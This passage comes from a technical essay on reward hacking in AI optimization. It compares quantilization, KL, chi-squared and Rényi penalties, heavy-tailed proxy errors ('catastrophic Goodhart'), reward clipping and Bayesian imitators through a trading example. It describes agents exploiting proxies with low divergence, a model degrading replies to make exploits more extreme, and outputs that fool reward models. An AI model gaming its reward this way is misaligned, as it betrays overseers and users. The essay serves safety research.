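| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,200 |
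| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% |

The protection from a cap on density ratios improves in proportion to the hack's rarity. The protection from a chi-squared limit improves only with the square root of that rarity, and the protection from a KL limit hardly improves at all.

In practice, designers can charge a price $\beta$ on $\chi^2$ itself, without the square root. This covers the worst case up to a constant, because $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2} \le \beta\chi^2 + \sigma^2/4\beta$. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero gives the best policy:

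$$\rho(a) = \frac{\max\{U(a) - t,\, 0\}}{2\beta},$$

where the threshold $t$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The agent drops actions that score below $t$ and weights the others by how far they exceed it. Unlike under KL regularization, an extra unit of score adds a fixed amount to the density ratio instead of multiplying it.

In the trading example, this gives:

| $\beta$ | Average score of ordinary orders | Expected harm | Expected true utility |
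|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 67 | 4 | 63 |
| 7 | 82 | 11 | 71 |
| 1 | 93 | 60 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 220 | −120 |

At its best weight, the chi-squared penalty gives an expected true utility of 71, between KL regularization's 54 and quantilization's 86. It also tolerates a poorly chosen weight better than the KL penalty does. Cutting the weight to a quarter of its best value reduces expected true utility from 71 to 56 under the chi-squared penalty, and from 54 to about −450 under KL regularization.

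An agent that relied on the guarantee itself would be much more cautious and would copy the human traders. Under the human policy, the hack gives the error a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 1,000, compared with only 29 for the ordinary scores. Each unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ can therefore gain at most 29 units of profit and risks 1,000. The designers would also probably underestimate $\sigma$, since a sample of 10,000 human orders almost certainly contains no hack and would give an estimate of zero.

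### The case for chi-squared in language models

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the chi-squared divergence measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, if the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's replies is $\varepsilon^2$, its average error under a new policy is at most about $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2}$. A small KL divergence does not bound this error, because it allows a very high density ratio on a reply where the reward model is badly wrong.

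They use this to limit what the agent loses compared with any other policy $\pi'$. Up to constant factors,

$$\text{loss} \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right].$$

The first term is the reward model's error on $\pi'$, the second is the cost of penalizing $\pi'$, and the third is the remaining overoptimization. With $\beta$ proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, all three are about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. The loss then depends only on how well the data cover $\pi'$. The reference policy has $C = 1$, so the agent can't do much worse than it. For a greedy agent or DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the policy that the data cover worst.

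Huang and colleagues give an example with four replies. The reference policy gives a safe reply, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare replies, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$, and a fourth reply, worth 0, has the remaining probability. If the data include neither rare reply, the reward model may swap their values. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the KL-regularized policy then gives the worthless rare reply 96% of the time and earns about 0.02. The policy their method aims for gives that reply 0.5% of the time and earns almost 0.5.

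Part of this difference comes from the choice of $\beta$. With the best $\beta$, about 0.145, the KL-regularized policy loses only 0.03 compared with the safe reply, but this is still around ten times the loss under chi-squared. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which DPO fails at every $\beta$.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of a density ratio, it uses the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to charging for both divergences. They tested it by training a language model with a billion parameters to summarize online posts. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged how often the summaries beat a baseline:

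| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the two methods differ by less than the variation between random seeds. The advantage appears when developers regularize too little or train too long. The comparison is also uneven, because the same $\beta$ regularizes more strongly in the chi-squared method.

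The bound's constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to find the best $\beta$ from data. The error $\varepsilon$ measures the distance from the reward that explains people's comparisons, so if people consistently prefer the wrong replies, more comparisons make $\varepsilon$ smaller without improving the policy.

### Proxies that correlate with true utility

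*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers can rarely bound a proxy's error at every option, because realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. It assumes only that the proxy and true utility have a correlation $r > 0$ under the reference policy, and derives a chi-squared penalty from that assumption.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sharpens the worst case. Rescale both quantities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them $u$ and $v$. Then $v = ru + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,z$, where the adversary chooses $z$ but must keep it uncorrelated with $u$. This gives

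$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] \;\ge\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[u]^2}.$$

If density ratios increase linearly with the score, the second square root is zero, and any positive correlation guarantees an improvement. In the trading example, the chi-squared policy with $\beta = 25$ meets this condition and gains 14 units over the human traders, although the correlation is only 0.02.

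The correlation is as hard to measure as the variance. If a sample of human orders contains no hack, proxy and true utility are identical in it, so the measured correlation is 1. The penalty then disappears, and the formula's optimal policy is to take the highest-scoring order every time.

### Penalties for leaving the data

Buckman and colleagues show that a penalty for diverging from the data is a pessimistic width penalty with an uninformative width. Their divergence penalty uses the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy into another. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designers know nothing else about the error on any action, moving a share $d$ of probability from one set of actions to another can add at most $d$ of unforeseen error. This bound is the divergence penalty, with a width of 1 on every action.

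For decisions over many steps, Buckman and colleagues split a policy's uncertainty into the uncertainty of the behaviour that produced the data and the difference between the two. The first part drops out because it is the same for every policy. In the second, they replace each step's uncertainty with its largest possible value. The penalty is then the total variation distance between the policy and that behaviour, divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts rewards at each later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this multiplies the distance by 10,000, although no policy can earn more than 100 in total. Even 1% of the penalty makes the agent copy the data exactly.

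When errors are bounded, a KL penalty is a looser form of pessimism, because the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Designers who have a tighter error bound than the trivial one can always replace the KL penalty with a tighter penalty, so Buckman and colleagues call uncertainty penalties strictly better.

The difference is clearest with unlimited data. Real confidence widths shrink to zero as records accumulate, so an agent that uses them approaches the best policy. The penalty for leaving the data doesn't shrink, so the agent can remain near mediocre behaviour. Shrinking the penalty as data accumulate would require a rule for how fast, and a principled rule would amount to calculating a width.

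Buckman and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld, where they could compute widths directly. In one experiment they had 2,000 records and varied the policy that collected them from random to optimal. In another they used a policy that was half random and varied the number of records from 1 to 200,000. The results broadly matched the theory:

- Imitation did well only when the policy that collected the data did.
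- The agent with no pessimism needed varied data, and approached the best policy as the records grew.
- The agent with a penalty for leaving the data did somewhat better than imitation but never approached the best policy.
- The agent with real widths did best overall and also approached the best policy.

In a test on four simple video games, neural networks learned from 500,000 records per game, with a penalty for leaving the data. These agents copied good players and improved somewhat on weaker ones. In Freeway, however, they barely beat imitation, even where an agent with no pessimism played almost perfectly.

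The claim that real widths are strictly better depends on the records containing the true reward. Trading records that contain only profit would never correct the hack's score. When the error comes from the proxy itself, a penalty that never shrinks has an advantage because it keeps the agent close to the human traders.

Neural networks still lacked usable uncertainty estimates in 2020, so Buckman and colleagues conceded that penalties for leaving the data were the only option with a theoretical basis for these networks. The approximate estimates adopted since then can take little computation. According to Hahami and colleagues, a Bayesian last layer adds little more than one matrix multiplication to each evaluation. Other reward models learn a distribution of rewards, so that training can target its lower end. Work by Huang and colleagues suggests using a reply's density ratio instead, which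 takes even less computation because training already calculates it. The ratio indicates how thinly the data cover the reply.

The table compares the assumptions behind each method. Its last column gives the trading agent's expected true utility.

| Method | What designers must know | What must have a limit | What they give up | Trading example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | A width for every option the agent can reach | The error at each option | Good options with large widths | 100 if the hack's width is above 105, about −1,000,000 if not |
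| Quantilization | A reference policy and its average harm | The average harm under the reference policy | Any action more than $1/q$ times likelier than before, even a reliably good one | 86 at the best fraction (0.14) |
| Chi-squared regularization | A reference policy and the spread of the error under it | The variance of the error | Part of the gain from the highest scores | 71 at the best price (7) |
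| KL regularization | A reference policy and how fast large errors become rarer | The exponential moment of the error | Nearly all improvement, if the price is high enough to cover rare, enormous errors | 54 at the best price (85) |

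## What happens when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed

When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, their exponential moment is infinite, so a KL penalty guarantees nothing about true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove something stronger. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and true utility is not, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy scores while barely diverging from the reference policy and achieving no more true utility than it does. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

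### Large errors for almost no divergence

The proof moves a little probability far into the tail. Choose a threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. The new policy gives the actions with an error above $t$ a total probability of $c/t$, and otherwise leaves relative probabilities alone. These actions have an average error of more than $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the mean error, however high the threshold. The KL divergence is at most about

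$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$. So as the threshold rises, the divergence shrinks to zero but the added error does not.

Suppose the errors follow the Pareto distribution from the first section, with a mean of 1 and $P(X>t) = 0.25/t^2$. Errors above $t$ average $2t$, so with $c = 10$ the policy adds about 20 to the mean error at every threshold:

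| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability of an error above $t$ | New probability | Added mean error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 40,000 | 10% | 20 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 400 million | 0.1% | 20 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00017 |

With $c = 1{,}000$, a threshold of a million adds 2,000 to the mean error at a KL divergence of 0.021 nats. This isn't possible with exponential errors, because the logarithm then equals $t$. With $c = 10$, for example, the divergence stays near 10 nats at any high threshold.

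At $t = 10{,}000$, the new policy takes an extreme action only once in 1,000 times, so a small sample of its actions would probably look normal. The extreme rewards could still show up in training logs, because an agent that learns by trial and error usually has to receive an enormous reward before it can learn to seek it, and a reward of 10,000 stands out when the average is 1. An agent that could work out from the reward function which actions score extremely highly would leave no such record.

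### From scores to language models

The construction changes a distribution of scores, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. To apply the construction to a language model, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of every reply that scores above $t$ by one factor and that of every other reply by another. Replies with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the original and changed distributions is the same for replies as for scores.

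A language model can represent the new distribution by giving each next token its probability conditional on the text so far. The average divergence per token is then no larger than the divergence over whole replies.

The proof assumes that each token has a predictable effect on the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold when a reward model scores replies. An agent in an unpredictable environment can't choose its outcomes as precisely, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

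### Why true utility stays at the reference level

If true utility is light-tailed, a small divergence can't raise its average much. Suppose true utility is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bound on the average error also applies to true utility, so a divergence of $d$ can raise its average by at most $\beta d + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Minimizing over $\beta$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$. In the table, the gain is at most $0.15\sigma$ at a threshold of 10,000 and $0.02\sigma$ at a threshold of a million, although the mean error rises by 20 in both cases.

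This limits only the gain. True utility can fall a long way if its lower tail is heavy, as in the trading example.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find these policies. When the proxy is heavy-tailed, the penalized objective has no maximum, and they think training would more likely raise both the score and the divergence, so true utility could grow. They are more pessimistic about a KL budget, or a penalty that developers adjust to hold the divergence near a target. They imagine an agent that can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme those exploits are. Once the average score is large, more extreme exploits raise it more than better replies do, so the agent lowers the quality of its replies to make the exploits more extreme within the limit on divergence.

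Kwa and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They trained a language model with a billion parameters and treated a reward model's score as true utility. The proxy was this score plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to steer the divergence towards a fixed target. Midway through training, the replies were reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later, the word filled much of the text and the proxy score exceeded a billion. They note that the result depends on the settings, and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

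### Why independent light-tailed errors do little damage

If true utility and error are independent under the reference policy, KL regularization handles light-tailed errors well. The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. By independence, the average of this product is the product of the averages, so the error cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V e^{V/\beta}]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{V/\beta}]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V e^{V/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{V/\beta}]}.$$

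The agent gains as much true utility as it would with a perfect proxy at the same $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls to zero, its average true utility rises towards the maximum over all actions.

Part of the policy's divergence still comes from raising the error $X$ rather than the true utility $V$. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The policy then raises the average of each by 2 and diverges by 4 nats, 2 of which come from raising $X$. With a perfect proxy, a divergence of 4 nats would have raised average true utility by 2.83.

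The cancellation requires $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]$ to be finite, and the gain continues as $\beta$ falls only if this expectation is finite at every $\beta$. Normal and bounded errors meet this condition, but exponential errors do not, even though they are light-tailed. If their mean is 1, the expectation is infinite whenever $\beta$ is 1 or less, and no best policy exists. The same condition applies to true utility.

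Kwa and colleagues state the result, their Theorem 4, for all light-tailed errors, and their proof is circular. They split the best policy's actions at the median proxy score. Actions above the median have at least the overall average true utility, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[V \mid U < \text{median}] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[V].$$

They then conclude that the left side becomes infinite because the last term does, but the last term is half the quantity they are trying to bound. The factorization above gives a valid proof under its stricter conditions.

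### Quantilizers with a very small fraction

Kwa and colleagues also analyse an agent that draws from the reference policy conditional on the proxy score being at least $t$. This agent is a quantilizer whose fraction $q$ is the reference policy's probability of scoring at least $t$, so their Theorems 5 and 6 describe what happens as $q$ shrinks to zero.

If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has a much lighter tail, the quantilizer's average true utility returns to the reference policy's average as $q$ shrinks (Theorem 5). Higher true utility hardly improves an option's chance of reaching a very high score, because a Pareto tail is nearly flat far out. For example, an option worth 2 needs an error of 98 to score 100, and an option worth 0 needs an error of 100. With the Pareto errors above, the better option is only 4% more likely to score at least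 100, and only 0.04% more likely to score at least 10,000.

Suppose one option in 100 has a true utility of 10 and the rest have 0, so the reference policy averages 0.1. The proxy's errors have a mean of 1 and are independent of true utility.

| Fraction $q$ | True utility with exponential errors | True utility with Pareto errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.012 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
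| 0.0023 | 9.96 | 2.7 |
| 0.00064 | 9.96 | 0.39 |
| 0.000025 | 9.96 | 0.12 |

The tail of the error distribution makes no difference until $q$ falls to about 0.012. Below that, shrinking $q$ doesn't reduce true utility under exponential errors, but it removes almost all the gain under Pareto errors. True utility still doesn't fall below 0.1. When errors are independent of true utility, a better option is always at least as likely to reach the threshold, so conditioning on a high score never shifts probability toward worse options.

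Theorem 6 covers errors, such as normal ones, whose tails are so light that the probability of exceeding $t+1$ becomes negligible compared with that of exceeding $t$ as $t$ grows. If true utility has no upper limit, it then grows without limit as $q$ shrinks. Exponential errors fall between the cases the two theorems cover, because each extra unit reduces the probability by the same factor. If true utility is normal with standard deviation 1 and the errors are exponential with mean 1, the gain in true utility levels off at 1.

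A simulation of best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 65,536 agrees with the theorems. Kwa and colleagues gave true utility twice the standard deviation of the error, so most of the variation in ordinary scores came from true utility. True utility rose steadily with $n$ when the errors were normal. It rose at first under most heavy-tailed errors, then declined from somewhere between $n = 100$ and $n = 1{,}000$. It never rose noticeably above zero when the errors came from a Lévy distribution, which has a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite.

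### When the error depends on true utility

Independence is the least plausible assumption in these results, and Kwa and colleagues say that real proxies seem to violate it. It isn't enough for the proxy to be unbiased at every level of true utility. In their counterexample, true utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. A score above 6 is then over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre option with a lucky error than from an option worth more than 6. As the threshold rises, average true utility tends to 1, not 0 as they say, because options near the top of the mediocre range need slightly less luck. Their point still stands, since optimization can never push the average above 1.

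Dependence between the error and true utility can also make optimization harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it damages the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example of the strong kind, in which the largest errors occur where true utility is lowest. In a simple version, true utility is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and an option with true utility $v$ has an exponentially distributed error with mean $1/v$. Options with an error of $x$ then have an average true utility of $2/(1+x)$, which is 0.02 at an error of 99, compared with 1 for the reference policy.

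The protection a quantilizer has left is its bound on expected harm, which holds however heavy the tail of the proxy's errors is and however those errors depend on the true reward, as long as the reference policy's expected harm is finite.

Dependence between the proxy's errors and true utility may also explain why training on small reward models can reduce true utility. Kwa and colleagues' theory predicts no such overoptimization if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. They suspect that replies with large errors tend to have features that people dislike, but they can't rule out that the tails are heavier than they measured.

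### Selected error at equal divergence

To isolate the effect of the tail, suppose all options are equally useful and differ only in their errors. A 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of 4.6 nats. The table compares its mean error with the highest mean error any policy can reach without exceeding that divergence.

| Policy | Exponential errors, mean 1 | Pareto errors, mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 1 |
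| 0.01-quantilizer | 5.6 | 10 |
| Highest mean error within 4.6 nats | 7.6 | No limit |

For exponential errors with mean 1, the top 1% starts at $\ln 100 = 4.6$ and averages 5.6. The worst policy within a KL budget of 4.6 has exponential errors with a larger mean $m$, where $m - 1 - \ln m = 4.6$. This gives $m \approx 7.6$, so the difference between the methods is modest. For Pareto errors, the top 1% starts at 5 and averages 10, well below the 100 that the cost bound allows, but no positive KL budget limits the mean error.

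*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses a similar example to show that rare bursts of strong optimization add little to the KL divergence. Suppose an agent copies the reference policy, except that once in every 14 decisions it takes the best of a million draws. Its divergence is less than 1 nat, but with the Pareto errors above, its mean error is about 65.

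The remedy that the paper proposes is the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\rho^\alpha\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}.$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which a quantilizer limits. Under a Rényi budget, the best policy makes the density ratio proportional to $\max\{U - t, 0\}^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ for some threshold $t$. At high orders the exponent is close to zero, so every action with $U$ above $t$ gets nearly the same ratio, as it does under a quantilizer.

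The paper proves that a Rényi budget limits how far the average proxy score can rise. The proof covers tails that shrink at least as fast as $e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$ for some $\theta > 0$, including heavy tails with $\theta$ below 1, but not power laws. For the Pareto errors here, the budget limits the mean error only when the Rényi order is above 2. Limiting the rise in proxy score doesn't guarantee that true utility improves.

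To test the idea, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model to stand in for true utility. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitude to the power 6, 8 or 10, which preserved the ranking of the replies. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they mostly rose and levelled off. Some of this improvement may come from heavier regularization, because all runs used the same penalty per nat and the Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises.

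### Pessimism with noisy records

A pessimistic agent has a good remedy for heavy-tailed noise in the records. If each record of an option's payoff has variance $v$, the plain average of $n$ records misses the true mean by more than $\sqrt{3v/(\delta n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) shows that this bound cannot be improved much for the plain average, because a payoff that is usually 0 and very rarely enormous produces deviations of about this size.

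Three estimators handle heavy tails better than the empirical mean. The median of means splits the records into groups and takes the median of the group means. The truncated mean leaves out records above a threshold that rises with the number of records. In Catoni's estimator, a record's influence grows only logarithmically with its distance from the estimate. All three have confidence widths that grow with $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ instead of $\sqrt{1/\delta}$, which matters most when an agent compares many options and needs every width to be valid at once.

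The table gives guaranteed widths at 95% confidence, in units of the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$:

| Estimator | One option | A million options at once |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.7 | 7,700 |
| Truncated mean | 6.9 | 16 |
| Median of means | 24 | 57 |
| Catoni's estimator | 3.5 | 8.2 |

The truncated mean's unit uses the root mean square of the records, which is at least as large as the standard deviation. With 10,000 records per option, the plain average needs a width of 77 standard deviations to cover a million options, and Catoni's estimator needs 0.08.

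Every confidence width requires a bound on the variance or some lower moment. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, widths shrink with the cube root of the number of records, so halving one takes eight times as many records, rather than the four needed when the variance is finite. The truncated mean takes the least computation to update, but it depends on where zero lies, so adding the same amount to every payoff can change the agent's choice. Catoni's estimator has the best constants but requires storing every record.

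Bubeck and colleagues designed these widths for agents that explore by adding them to the estimate, but a pessimistic agent can subtract them instead. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) applies robust estimators to decisions over many steps. It points out that an algorithm that keeps the plain average must use intervals that are either wrong or wider than the rewards themselves.

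Reward models trained on comparisons need this remedy less, because each comparison records only which reply a person preferred and so can't contain an extreme value.

### Pessimism with extreme errors and heavy-tailed beliefs

Robust estimators don't help when the finished proxy overrates a few options. If a million options are equally good and have equal uncertainty widths, the chosen option's error averages 14 when the errors are exponential with mean 1, and 890 when they are Pareto with mean 1.

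When the agent has a belief about each option's reward, heavy tails cause the opposite problem. If the belief has a heavy lower tail, the effective reward $-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ is minus infinity at every $\beta$. Suppose the agent believes a reply's reward is 5 minus a Pareto-distributed loss with mean 1. The average reward is 4, but the effective reward is minus infinity. Every other reply with such a tail also has an effective reward of minus infinity, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

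With a finite ensemble, the result is finite but depends mostly on the lowest score. If nine members score a reply at 5 and one scores it at −50, the effective reward at $\beta = 1$ is −47.7. Hahami and colleagues therefore suggest measuring pessimism by quantiles when beliefs are heavy-tailed. One such measure is conditional value at risk, which averages the worst fraction of outcomes. In the Pareto example, the worst 10% of outcomes average 1.8 and the worst 1% average −5. These averages are finite whenever the mean is, and designers set the degree of caution by choosing the fraction.

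### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 2.

Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's text, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens. The best string from their automated search was far too improbable to matter under a KL penalty, as the section on KL regularization explained.

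Later work also found light-tailed rewards on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) drew 5,000 scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tails closely matched a normal distribution with a cut-off. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like their training data.

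These measurements cover the proxy score, but the error can have a different tail. Kwa and colleagues consider it unlikely that the errors are heavy-tailed when the score is light-tailed, because true utility would need an equally heavy tail that cancelled them. The sample can also miss rare replies. With 16,000 replies, the chance of including one whose probability is one in a million is only 1.6%, however large its error.

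An optimizer can find errors that sampling misses. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that optimizing against a top-ranked reward model produced nonsense that outscored GPT-5's answers in all 800 test cases, although random token sequences scored low. The threat such outputs pose to a KL-regularized agent depends on their probability under the reference policy, which is likely to be tiny.

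The shape of a tail is also hard to estimate. It is described by a number $\xi$, which is positive for a power law, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a bounded one. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of the usual fit as about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of samples in the tail. With the top 1% of 16,000 samples, $m = 160$ and the standard error is about 0.08 for an exponential tail, which makes it hard to tell from a power law with an exponent of 10, for which $\xi = 0.1$.

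The Hill estimator, which Kwa and colleagues used, averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest values to a cut-off. It gives a positive number even for light-tailed data, so they checked whether the estimate settles as the cut-off changes. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the same estimator separately for each prompt to decide how far to trust the highest scores among candidate replies. Using only the few best replies makes the estimate noisy, while using many lets ordinary replies bias it.

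### Clipping the proxy

The simplest protection is to bound the scores, since a bounded score can't be heavy-tailed and catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense then can't occur. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a training reward between 0 and 1 and attributes the stability of its method to this bound. Kwa and colleagues mention Atari games, where researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

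Clipping helps KL regularization a lot in the trading example. If every score above 100 counts as 100, the hack scores the same as the best ordinary order, so the exponential no longer gives the hack more weight than that order.

| $\beta$ | Expected true utility, unclipped | Expected true utility, clipped at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 54 | 58 |
| 20 | −670 | 76 |
| 10 | −180,000 | 80 |
| 5 | −1,000,000 | 75 |
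| 1 | −1,000,000 | −1 |

Clipping raises the best result from 54 to 80, close to the best quantilizer's 86, and a poor choice of $\beta$ no longer causes a sudden disaster. Clipping works because it limits how much the agent can gain by seeking out the hack, even though the hack's error barely falls, from 1,000,200 to 1,000,100.

The designers don't need to know about the hack to choose this limit. They could use the highest score in a sample of 10,000 human orders, which would be almost exactly 100 even though the sample almost certainly contains no hack. Clipping at 150 instead would reduce the best result to about 60.

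Designers have to clip each score before averaging. If they apply a bounded function to the average score instead, the agent can still raise that average enormously through rare extreme scores and get nearly the maximum reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues conclude that every near-optimal policy is then about as useful as the reference policy.

The main argument against clipping is that extreme scores are sometimes real. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to care about huge gains or losses. Suppose a strategy earns 1 unit on 999 trades out of 1,000 and loses 10,000 on the other. It loses about 9 units per trade on average, but with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, it appears to earn 0.998, close to the maximum. Clipping only high scores avoids this mistake,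 but the agent still has no incentive to pursue exceptionally good options.

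## When the reference policy is itself uncertain

Quantilization and KL regularization can work with a poor proxy, but only if the reference policy rarely does harm. In the trading example, the reference policy was the human traders' behaviour, which includes the hack once in a million orders. Designers can't use that behaviour directly, so they train a model to predict the orders in their records, and this model becomes the reference policy. Density ratios and KL divergence then measure the agent's distance from the model instead of from the traders.

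A model can predict people well and still overrate things they almost never do. Suppose a Bayesian model starts with no idea how often the hack occurs and treats every frequency as equally likely. After 10,000 orders without a hack, it gives the next order a 1 in 10,002 chance of being one. This is a reasonable conclusion from the records, but it is 100 times too high. The agents that performed best with the true reference policy then do badly:

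| Model's probability of the hack | Quantilizer, $q = 0.14$ | KL regularization, $\beta = 85$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (correct) | 86 | 54 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −610 | −490 |

Training on more ordinary records corrects such errors slowly. Training minimizes the log ratio of the people's probability density to the model's, averaged over the people's behaviour, so giving a probability of 1 in 10,000 to something they never do adds only 0.0001 nats per order. The KL penalty instead averages the log ratio of the agent's density to the model's over the agent's behaviour. Both divergences can therefore be tiny while the agent's divergence from the people is infinite. Suppose the traders never place some order, and the model and the agent both place it one time in 1,000 but otherwise match the traders. The traders' divergence from the model is then 0.001 nats and the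 agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the traders is infinite.

### Simple behaviour in new situations

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove a stronger result about Bayesian imitators. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how the demonstrators choose actions, weighting each hypothesis by its prior probability and its fit to the records. In the proof, the hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. This is Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the preference for simple explanations.

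Records can rule out a hypothesis only if it predicted something different from what happened. One program might predict human traders well, while another makes the same predictions until the stock exchange first opens on a Sunday and always predicts the hack after that. If the exchange has never opened on a Sunday, both programs fit the records equally well. The second is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to give it a weight that is a substantial fraction of the first one's.

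The theorem concerns an agent that maximizes a proxy $U$ and uses the Bayesian imitator $\xi$ as its reference policy. Let $E$ be an event that happens for the first time at the end of history $h$, and let $K(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For any target $v$ below the highest expected score the agent could get, some policy $\pi$ scores above $v$ with

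$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; \big[K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d\big]\,\ln 2 \ \text{ nats}.$$

In words, after any simple unprecedented event, the agent can pursue a nearly maximal score at a small total cost in KL divergence, however safe the demonstrators are. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search over policies and a few conditional statements. The third term describes the number that tells the search when to stop, which is the target multiplied by the imitator's probability of the history so far. (The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ where its proof multiplies. In nats, this makes the stated limit about twice as loose as necessary, but still true.)

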